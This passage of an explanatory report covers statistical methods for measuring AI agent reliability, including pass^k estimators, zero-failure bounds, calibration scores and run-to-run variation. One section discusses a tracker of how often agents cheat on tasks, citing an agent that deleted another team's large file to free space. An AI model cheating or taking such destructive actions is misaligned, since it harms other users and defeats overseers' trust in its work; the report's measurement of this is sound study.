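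Resetting the database does not remove conditions that the runs share. Suppose a payment service works on half of all days, and the agent succeeds on 90% of runs when it works and 10% when it does not. The average success rate is 50%. Three runs on different days all succeed 12.5% of the time, but three runs on the same day all succeed 36.5% of the time. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that a shared condition can only raise pass^k above the k-th power of the average, and recommends treating a large gap as a warning that the runs are not independent. This check works for one task tested on several occasions. It would raise false alarms for a benchmark average, since the gap between 0.134 and 0.043 arose from differences in task difficulty even though the runs were independent.

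### Bias and uncertainty in pass^k

Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance of the unbiased estimator for one task:

variance = Σ (from r = 1 to k) [C(k, r) × C(N − k, k − r) / C(N, k)] × (p^(2k − r) − p^(2k))

The formula compares two groups of k runs, each chosen at random from the same N. The part in square brackets is the probability that the groups have exactly r runs in common. Two such groups contain 2k − r different runs, so the probability that all of them succeed is p^(2k − r). Without any overlap it would be p^(2k), and the difference is the covariance due to the shared runs.

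For an agent with a success rate p of 80% on a task, the true pass^3 is 51%. An estimate from ten runs has a standard error of 25 points, which makes it nearly useless for a single task. Averaging over 500 such tasks reduces the standard error to about 1.1 points. These standard errors apply to a fixed benchmark. To generalize to a wider population of tasks, the evaluator must add the between-task variance, which for pass^k is the variance of p^k instead of p.

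Some evaluators use a simpler "plug-in" estimate, (c/N)^k. It is too high on average, because overestimates of the success rate raise the result more than equal underestimates lower it. In the same example, the plug-in estimate of pass^3 averages 55% with ten runs and 63% with three. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) shows that the plug-in estimate of pass@k is too low for a similar reason. Adding tasks does not reduce either bias. With 500 tasks and ten runs each, the upward bias in pass^3 is 3.7 points, more than three times the standard error.

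In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) deliberately used the plug-in estimate for Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks with 20 runs each, because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes. An agent that succeeds in 19 of 20 runs on a task gets an unbiased pass^20 estimate of zero, which looks absurd next to the plug-in estimate of 36%.

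The objection is fair for a single task, but in a benchmark average the zeros are balanced by the estimates of 100% for tasks with 20 successes. If the agent's true success rate is 95% on every task, its true pass^20 is 36%. The unbiased estimates also average 36%, while the plug-in estimates average 52%. The unbiased version is therefore the better one to publish for a whole benchmark.

Li and colleagues also count API errors and other system faults as failed runs. This matters a great deal at large k, since faults in 1% of runs would reduce an otherwise perfect agent's pass^20 to 82%.

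The evaluator estimates the standard error by substituting the observed success rate for p in the variance formula, so the estimate is zero if every run succeeded or every run failed. Milletarì and Kundu warn that a zero standard error does not establish that the true rate is 100% or 0%. The normal approximation for pass@1 has the same fault, and for one task the same remedy, the Wilson interval, works here. For 20 successes in 20 runs, the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%, and raising both ends to the fifth power gives an interval of 42% to 100% for pass^5.

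A Bayesian analysis also avoids estimating a failure rate of zero when every run succeeds. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Don't Pass@k* as an alternative way to rank models, with intervals for the underlying success probabilities. If the analyst first assumes that all success rates are equally likely, the expected value of pass^k after N successes in N runs is (N + 1)/(N + k + 1). For 20 runs and k = 5, this is 81%, while the unbiased estimate is 100%.

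The starting assumption that low success rates are as common as high ones can distort the results when there are many tasks and few runs of each. If an agent succeeds 99% of the time on every task and gets five runs at each, the Bayesian estimates of its success rate will average (4.95 + 1)/7, or 85%, however many tasks the benchmark has, because the assumption lowers every estimate. Analysts can reduce this error by estimating the spread of success rates from all the tasks together.

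### Extrapolating to more runs

The unbiased estimators do not exist when k is larger than N, the number of runs per task, so an evaluator who wants to estimate pass^10 from two runs per task must make an assumption about how success rates vary between tasks. For evaluations with few runs, *Few Trials, Many Metrics* uses mixtures of beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. *Extrapolation Is an Assumption* (Dewasurendra, 2026) studies how far the data can show whether such assumptions are correct.

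Two runs per task can fail to distinguish agents whose success rates vary differently across tasks, as a constructed example shows. Agent A always succeeds on half its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the others. Agent B succeeds 93.3% of the time on 90% of its tasks and 60% of the time on the rest. An evaluator who ran each agent twice on an unlimited number of tasks would see two successes on 82% of tasks, one on 16% and none on 2% for both agents. The last column shows a single beta distribution that fits those results equally well.

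| Metric | Agent A | Agent B | Fitted beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| pass^2 | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| pass^10 | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| pass^100 | 50% | 0.1% | 11% |

The beta estimate of pass^10 would be tolerable for either agent. The beta estimate of pass^100 would be wrong for both, and no goodness-of-fit test on two runs per task could detect the error. More tasks would only narrow the interval around the 11%. The evaluator needs more runs on the same tasks to tell the agents apart, even though spreading runs over new tasks is better for estimating an average success rate.

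### When no run has failed

Evaluators of very reliable agents often have no failures to count. Suppose the true failure rate is f. The probability of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − f)^n, which gets smaller as f rises. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, called the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Twenty clean runs give an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate. This bound is a little lower than the upper limit of the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval because it puts all of the 5% risk of error on one side.

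| Success rate to support | Clean runs needed | Failures a day at that rate, with 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 1 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 0.1 |

With one failure, showing 99.9% reliability takes about 4,740 runs. Good agents will often fail the stricter test, which requires 2,995 runs without a failure. An agent that fails once in 10,000 runs on average, a tenth of the target failure rate, still has a 26% chance of failing the test. Repeating the test until the agent passes does not solve this, because an agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing each time but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

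The bound also applies only to the population that the runs represent. An evaluator who runs the agent 30 times on each of 100 tasks has 3,000 runs but only 100 draws from the customers' requests. If the agent always fails on one kind of request that makes up 2% of the total, a random sample of 100 tasks has a 13% chance of including none of that kind. If all 3,000 runs succeed, then without further assumptions they support a failure rate below 0.1% on those 100 tasks and below about 3% on new ones.

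In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini examined this problem for critical aircraft systems, where the target was one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a test would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one system. They argued that no feasible amount of testing could show that a system met this target. They also gave a Bayesian version of the argument. If a system has run for some time without failure, an observer with no other evidence should give it only about an even chance of lasting as long again. The formula for pass^k after N clean runs gives the same result, since for k = N it equals (N + 1)/(2N + 1), which is just over a half.

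Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

A 99.9% target for a refund agent is modest compared with these. A developer can also simulate 3,000 runs in parallel, so the number of runs is a smaller obstacle than it is for cars. It is harder to write 3,000 different requests that resemble real ones and to mark the results accurately. For an agent that can delete a company's records, a sensible target might be one failure in a million runs. Testing that would require about three million realistic cases, which is probably more than a developer could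 produce.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Some researchers try to predict rare failures from the runs that came closest to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability, however small, that a model produces a given harmful output for each test query. They found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, and used the trend to forecast behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The probabilities provide far more information than a count of zero failures, because two queries may both have produced safe answers even though one had a 1 in 100 chance of failure and the other had a 1 in a billion chance.

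The forecast depends on the trend continuing and on users sending the same mix of queries as the testers. Suppose one refund request in 100,000 involves a currency that the payment tool mishandles, so the agent always fails on it. A test of 1,000 queries will miss that currency 99% of the time, and the failure probabilities of the other queries will not reveal the problem. At 1,000 requests a day, the company would encounter it about once every 100 days. Such forecasts are therefore more credible for failures whose probability rises gradually across queries than for failures with a separate cause. The probability of a particular outcome is also much harder to calculate for an agent that takes many steps than for a single answer.

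### Cheating rates in Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It calculates the share of runs with cheating in each scenario, then averages these shares over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 0.8% in early December 2026, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using.

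The precision of the 0.8% depends first on the number of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, but does not give the number of variants. With one variant per scenario, there would be 125 runs, and 0.8% would be a single cheating run. The design probably had more runs or spread them unevenly across scenarios, because the scores of 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 4.1% for two Claude models do not correspond to whole numbers of runs out of 125. The table shows the Wilson interval for several possible designs, assuming that all runs are independent.

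| Variants per scenario | Runs | Runs with cheating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 1 | 0.1% to 4.4% |
| 2 | 250 | 2 | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| 4 | 500 | 4 | 0.3% to 2.0% |
| 10 | 1,250 | 10 | 0.4% to 1.5% |

Runs of the same scenario are unlikely to be independent, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. For example, the agent could have averaged 0.8% by cheating in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. The standard error across scenarios would then be 0.8 percentage points, as large as the rate itself, no matter how many runs Gray Swan made. Faisal describes the figure as 0.8% of scenarios, which cannot be right because one scenario in 25 is 4%.

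Faisal's published interval for another model, Claude Opus 5.5, gives a better idea of the precision. It runs from 1.2% to 7.8% around a rate of 4.1%. If that is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as 140 independent runs would produce. With the same effective number of runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's interval would be roughly 0.2% to 4%. The tracker is therefore good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less in these scenarios than Gemini 4 Hydrogen, but weak evidence that it cheats less than Claude Opus 5.5. Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scenario by scenario might show which cheats less, although at rates this low a few false alarms by the grader could decide the order.

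A company should be even more cautious about using 0.8% to forecast how its own agents will behave. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios to test for hazards rather than drawing them at random from ordinary work. Even if the 25 scenarios had been a random sample and a model had cheated in none of them, the upper bound on the share of ordinary work scenarios in which it reliably cheats would be 11%.

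## Theory and simulation: scores for stated confidence

A company can use an agent that fails on one refund request in ten if the company has some warning of which requests will fail. Many evaluators therefore collect a confidence for each task, a number between 0 and 1 that should equal the probability of success. They compare these numbers with the results, usually using expected calibration error, AUROC and the Brier score. All three scores depend on how the evaluator obtained the confidence.

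### Obtaining a confidence

The simplest way to measure an agent's confidence is to ask the agent, but the timing of the question matters. *Blind Spots* (2026), which compares small and large language models on command-line tasks, showed each model only the task instruction, asked five times for its chance of success and averaged the replies. Rabanser and colleagues ask after the agent has finished. A company could use an estimate made beforehand to decide who should handle a request. A later estimate can take account of events during the run, such as an error message from a payment tool, so it is suited to deciding whether to accept the result.

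A model's stated confidence can be nearly useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

Evaluators who can see a model's token probabilities can calculate its confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in its answer, usually as a geometric mean so that length alone does not lower the score. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that combines token probabilities with stated confidence, using the probabilities of the digits that could follow "0." when the model states its confidence. If the next digit is 9 with probability 60% and 7 with probability 40%, the confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.87.

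A third option is to run the system several times on the same task and use the share of runs that reach the most common answer as its confidence. This works without access to token probabilities, but a system that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 100%.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how token confidence changes with the prompt used to calculate it. They used five open models' answers to four sets of short questions, and kept the answers and their marks fixed. Average token confidence was 15% when calculated after the bare question and 73% when calculated after the prompt that had produced the answers. Its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.57 to 0.76. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, so it performed better than token confidence calculated after the bare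 question but worse than token confidence calculated after the original prompt.

The wording of an answer also affects stated confidence. On a set of trivia questions, the models' stated confidence was about two points lower for the answer key's first accepted spelling of the correct answer than for another model's wrong answer. Kim and Kang tested only open models and short answers, so the size of these effects may differ for agents.

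### Three scores on ten requests

Suppose an agent handles ten refund requests. It states 90% confidence on five, of which four succeed, and 60% confidence on the other five, of which two succeed.

For the expected calibration error (ECE), the evaluator sorts the tasks into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and calculates:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of tasks in the bin) × |success rate in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

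Here it is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = (pairs in which the success has the higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / (successes × failures)

Pairing each of the six successes with each of the four failures gives 24 pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, and 10 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24 = 0.71. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means confidence separates successes from failures perfectly.

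The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. For the ten requests, the score is (4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36)/10 = 0.225.

The table shows how the scores would change if the agent had the same ten results but gave different confidences.

| Confidence given | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
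| 90% on five requests, 60% on five | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.225 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 80% on five requests, 40% on five | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

An agent that always states its average success rate as its confidence has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help identify failures. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports AUROC alongside ECE for this reason. However, AUROC cannot distinguish the overconfident agent in the top row from the calibrated one in the bottom row.

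How ties are scored can matter when an agent gives the same confidence on many tasks. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print gives ties no credit, which would reduce the agent's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.50. Princeton's *Methodology*, which documents their evaluation framework, gives them half credit.

### Chance alone raises the calibration error

An agent that states 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of tasks in the long run is perfectly calibrated. On any one test, its success rate will be a little above or below 80%, and ECE counts a gap in either direction as error. Over 26 tasks, the number of τ-bench tasks Rabanser and colleagues use, the gap averages 0.06, and it is 0.16 or more in about one test in 20. They run each task five times, which reduces this error only to the extent that results vary from run to run.

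The bias is larger for an agent that uses more levels of confidence, because each bin contains fewer tasks. If a perfectly calibrated agent spreads 25 tasks evenly over confidences of 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%, its ECE will average 0.15. This agent will usually look worse calibrated than one that always states 80%, even though its confidence is far more informative. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) warns that the overestimate can differ between models, so a small test may rank them wrongly. Errors in the answer key also make a correct, confident agent look overconfident.

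Using fewer, wider bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose an agent succeeds on 79% of the tasks where it states 71% confidence, and on 71% of an equal number where it states 79%. A bin that contains both groups shows no error, because its average confidence and its success rate are both 75%.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied bias in calibration error estimates by simulating outputs that resembled those of ten image classifiers. They set the true calibration error in the simulations, so they could compare the estimates with it. The standard method was most biased for perfectly calibrated models. Bins with equal numbers of examples did better than bins of equal width, which put nearly all examples in the top bin because the classifiers' confidence was mostly near 100%. With fewer than 500 examples, only errors above ten percentage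 points were reliably detectable, and detecting an error of two points required more than 10,000 examples.

Two alternatives did better than the standard method. The first adds bins as long as the success rate keeps rising from each bin to the next, and it was less biased than the second for models with realistic calibration errors. The second, the debiased estimator, subtracts the squared gap that chance would produce in each bin, estimated as y(1 − y)/(n − 1) for a bin with n tasks and observed success rate y. It was better for perfectly calibrated models. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) recommends debiasing for tests of whether a model is calibrated, because tests that use the uncorrected score reject well-calibrated models too often. The correction is sound for squared gaps, but ECE normally uses absolute gaps, and *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*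 describes its version for those as a heuristic.

*The Confidence Trap* (2026) shows the same dependence on sample size for language models. It drew random subsets from 771 test sentences about gender bias. Average ECE was 0.263 with 50 sentences and 0.240 with 500, and the standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008. The 0.008 is probably too low, because each subset of 500 contained nearly two thirds of all the sentences, so the subsets overlapped heavily. The upward bias in ECE from small samples was modest because the model was badly calibrated.

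Sampling error matters more when the true calibration error is small. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044 without reasoning and 0.050 with a medium amount on 47 trick questions, and it treats the two as indistinguishable. An agent that always said 80% and was right 80% of the time would have an average ECE of about 0.05 on 47 questions, so both scores could be due to chance.

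An evaluator can use simulation to check whether an agent's expected calibration error (ECE) could be due to chance. The evaluator keeps the agent's stated confidences, draws random results as if each confidence were the true probability of a correct answer, and recalculates ECE, repeating the draw a few thousand times. If the actual ECE falls well within the simulated range, the test provides no good evidence of miscalibration. With around 1,000 questions per test, the choice of estimator hardly matters. Kim and Kang tried four, and switching between them changed their comparison by less than 0.03 on average, about a tenth of the effect of changing the prompt.

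### The Brier score and accuracy

The Brier score is a plain average, so it has no binning bias. Its weakness is that it mixes the quality of the confidence with the success rate. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the parts step by step. In a bin where the agent gives confidence c and succeeds at rate q, the average squared error is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

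Averaged over all the tasks, (c − q)² is the calibration term. The average of q(1 − q) equals a(1 − a), where a is the overall success rate, minus the variance of q between bins. That variance is the resolution, and it is large when the agent's confidence picks out groups of tasks with very different success rates. Therefore:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + a(1 − a)

For the agent that said 90% and 60%, this is 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225. Statisticians often call the calibration term "reliability", a word that already has other meanings. The last term, the base-rate uncertainty, depends only on accuracy.

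An agent that always gives its own success rate has a calibration term and a resolution of zero, so its Brier score is a(1 − a). Princeton reports "1 minus Brier" so that higher is better, and this rises with accuracy even though the confidence remains uninformative:

| Accuracy | Brier score | 1 minus Brier |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 |

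Rabanser and colleagues use 1 minus the Brier score as their entire measure of predictability, which makes up a third of their overall reliability score. This measure depends on raw accuracy, although they describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent whose accuracy rose from 50% to 95% would gain 0.20 in predictability and 0.07 in overall reliability without getting any better at recognising its failures.

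Miscalibration affects the Brier score much less than accuracy does. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) shows that an error of ε in stated confidence adds ε² to the expected score. Being ten points overconfident on every task therefore raises the score by 0.01, while an increase in accuracy from 80% to 90% lowers it by 0.07.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, treat a lower Brier score as better calibration. They tested 15 commercial models and one human volunteer on 200 multiple-choice questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 with 82.7% accuracy, and the volunteer scored 0.105 with 70.5%. The scores are almost equal, but constant confidence would have given 0.143 at Gemini's accuracy and 0.208 at the volunteer's.

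The Brier skill score, which *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) describes as a normalization by the score of a naive system, makes this comparison directly:

skill = 1 − Brier score / a(1 − a)

The figure is 28% for Gemini and 50% for the volunteer. The volunteer's confidence better indicated which answers were right, but Gemini made up the difference by answering more questions correctly. The result is weak evidence about people in general because there was only one volunteer, who had internet access.

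An agent can assess itself well and still get a low skill score. The refund agent that has a 90% chance of success on every task can do no better than state 90% each time, which gives it a skill of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. The agent that always fails on the same tenth of tasks could in principle reach 100% skill. Hoessly makes the same point about medical predictions, where a score near a(1 − a) may only mean that the true risks are all similar.

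### AUROC when failures are few

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. An agent whose confidence is 99% on every success and 98% on every failure has a perfect AUROC, even though it fails every task to which it assigns 98%.

*Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) found almost no relationship between AUROC and accuracy across 484 image classifiers (rank correlation 0.03). AUROC therefore seems less tied to accuracy than the Brier score, at least for image classifiers. The result does not support some researchers' objection that AUROC rewards less accurate models.

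The precision of an AUROC estimate depends on accuracy, because each pair it compares consists of one success and one failure. If confidence is unrelated to success and there are no ties, the standard error of AUROC with s successes and f failures is sqrt((s + f + 1)/(12sf)).

| Successes | Failures | Standard error of AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 13 | 0.12 |
| 24 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 998 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 240 | 20 | 0.07 |

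An agent that chose its confidences at random and had 24 successes and two failures would have a 9% chance of an AUROC above 0.8. Almost a thousand more successes would barely lower that chance. To get a more reliable AUROC for a very dependable agent, an evaluator has to find more failures. AUROC is undefined if there are no failures.

### Trusting, checking or deferring

Calibration and AUROC do not always improve together, as Rabanser and colleagues found for some recent agents, so the choice of score should depend on the decision. A company that wants to take stated confidence at face value, for instance to forecast how many refunds will go wrong next week, needs good calibration. ECE suits this purpose if the test is large or the evaluator accounts for chance variation. A calibrated agent would be adequate even if it gave the same confidence every time, because the forecast depends only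 on averages.

If staff have time to check a fixed number of requests, the company needs a good ranking, and AUROC is more relevant. In the ten-request example, staff who checked the five requests with the lowest confidence would find three of the four failures, whether the agent had said 60% or 40%. The share of failures found at the company's own checking capacity is even more useful, because AUROC averages over every possible capacity.

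Deferring requests automatically requires both calibration and ranking. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) assigns a correct answer a value of 1, an error −t/(1 − t) and a deferral 0. Answering is then worthwhile only if the probability of success is at least t. If a wrong refund costs six times what a correct one saves, t is 6/7, or 86%. The agent that states 90% confidence when its real success rate is 80% will handle five requests, gaining four and losing six, for a net loss of two. The agent that states 80% and 40% has the same AUROC but defers all ten requests and loses nothing.

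A company that knows its costs should compare agents by this net gain. Otherwise, it could use the Brier skill score, which reflects both calibration and ranking. However, the Brier score penalises extreme overconfidence only slightly more than milder overconfidence. A failure at 99.9% confidence adds 0.998 to the sum, and a failure at 90% adds 0.81. Wu and colleagues propose a score that averages the net gain over all values of t, which gives −5.9 and −1.4 for the same two failures. They found that models with similar ECE could differ greatly on this score because of rare, very confident errors.

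Applying the threshold in the company's own software is safer than letting the agent decide when to defer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence stayed informative, but the models did not use it when deciding whether to abstain. The company also has to set the threshold with the prompt it will use in practice, because Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted to token confidence under one prompt did not carry over to another.

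## Experiments: running the same agents many times

Most papers on AI agents report scores from a single run per task, which cannot show how much the scores would change on a repeat run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation on the 500 software bugs of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three open models with two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and pass the results back to it. They tested each of the six resulting agents at temperature zero and at the model developer's recommended temperature. With ten runs per task at each temperature, this came to 60,000 runs.

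For each agent and temperature, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The table gives the average score and standard deviation for five of the six agents.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
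| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |

The standard deviation is more useful than the range for planning other tests, because a range grows with the number of runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest and lowest of ten scores will differ by about 4.6 points on average, but two scores will differ by about 1.7. A developer who runs an agent once before and once after a change would see an improvement of two points or more about one time in six, even if the change did nothing.

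Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an evaluator must run each agent nine times per task to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement, and 36 times to have the same chance of detecting a one-point improvement. These figures are for accuracy on the benchmark, so even after 36 runs the evaluator may not know whether the improvement carries over to bugs outside it.

An average score also doesn't show how consistently an agent solves the same bug. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym averaged 34.4%, but it solved 52.9% of bugs at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and only 15.5% in all five (pass^5).

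### Why identical runs differ

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why identical runs usually give different outputs even at a temperature of zero, where a model always chooses its most likely next token. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, a program that computes (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gets 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

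Rounding differences between runs arise mainly because a server processes many users' requests together in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects how the processor splits up its sums, so one user's output can depend on how many other people are using the model at that moment. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. Many engineers instead blame parallel processors that finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one graphics processor and got identical results each time.

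A single different token can change an agent's result, because the model chooses each new token based on its earlier output. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the typical pair of runs first differed at the fifth token with the recommended temperature and at the 56th with temperature zero.

Bjarnason and colleagues trace one such case, a task to change the web framework Django. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then the agent planned to search for the relevant class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file and later inserted its code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

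Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier. The standard deviation rose for four of the six agents and stayed the same for two. However, ten runs give a standard deviation accurate only to within about a quarter, and none of the four increases is statistically significant on its own. The effect on DeepSWE-preview's average score was much clearer, with a drop of 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other. This supports Miller's advice not to lower the temperature just to reduce noise.

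Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, removed the batch effect as well. They ran three small open models on OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary desktop software. They set the temperature to zero and used inference software whose results do not depend on batch size. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model.

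Pass^3 was still below the average success rate, at 18.0% against 25.9% for OpenCUA. The two would have been equal if the agent and the desktop had both behaved identically every time. The remaining variation probably came from the desktop, for example from how quickly windows loaded. Even cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, while a smaller drop for OpenAI's GPT-5 was not statistically significant.

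Unclear instructions were another source of inconsistency. When several readings of a task are reasonable, an agent may choose a different one on each run, and the marking script accepts only some of them. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state what the script required:

| Model | pass^3, original instructions | pass^3, clarified instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% |
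| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% |

The researchers tried to avoid giving away solutions, but instructions written from the marking script may still contain hints that a real user would not give, so part of the gain probably comes from extra help. Still, a low pass^3 on this benchmark partly reflects unclear tasks, and an agent that could ask its user a question might do better. In another experiment, a simulated user explained what was wrong after each failure and allowed up to five retries. Pass^3 rose to 63% to 71%, compared with 50% to 67% when the agents learned only that they had failed.

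### Hardware and other shared conditions

Repeated runs on one computer system cannot show which errors the system causes. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six settings for computing resources. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory or processor use. With no limit, the success rate was six percentage points higher than under the strictest setting, and the share of tasks that failed because of the infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

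Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, prevented crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that amount, the score rose by almost four points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6, so the agent was solving tasks it could not solve before. For example, on a task that involves fitting a statistical model, some language models start by installing a large set of data-science packages and run out of memory under a strict limit, while others write the mathematics themselves.

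The benchmark therefore measures somewhat different abilities under different limits. Anthropic recommends publishing the guaranteed resources and the limit at which the system stops a task, and being sceptical of leads under three points unless the settings match. The three-point threshold comes mostly from one benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, and Anthropic gives no significance test for this difference.

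Anthropic's engineers also noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, although they did not measure this. A condition like this would affect many tasks in the same run. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) may show a similar effect in 23 runs of one agent on LiveMCPBench, which has 95 tool-use tasks graded by a language model. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

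If each task's result varied independently, the standard deviation would be at most sqrt(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) = 4.7 points, and it would reach that limit only if all the tasks were equally hard. Chance could explain an observed standard deviation slightly above the limit. But tasks usually differ in difficulty, which would lower the limit, so a shared cause seems likely, such as an online tool that was unavailable for a whole run. Spreading the runs over several days would help average out such causes.

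Run-to-run variation is sometimes small. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) tested ten models five times each on 28 tasks with particle-physics software. The average standard deviation was 1.3 points, and 82.5% of the model-task pairs had the same outcome in all five runs. An average can stay stable even when results on individual tasks change between runs, because successes on some tasks offset failures on others. When *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent five times, the overall quality score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but half of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others.

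### The Princeton suite

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University designed their twelve metrics to measure this kind of inconsistency separately from average success. They took the four dimensions from safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. All the metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher scores are better.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2q − 1)², where q is the share of a task's runs that succeeded |
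| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often they used each type of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of edits needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's |
| Consistency | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean for cost, time and similar quantities |
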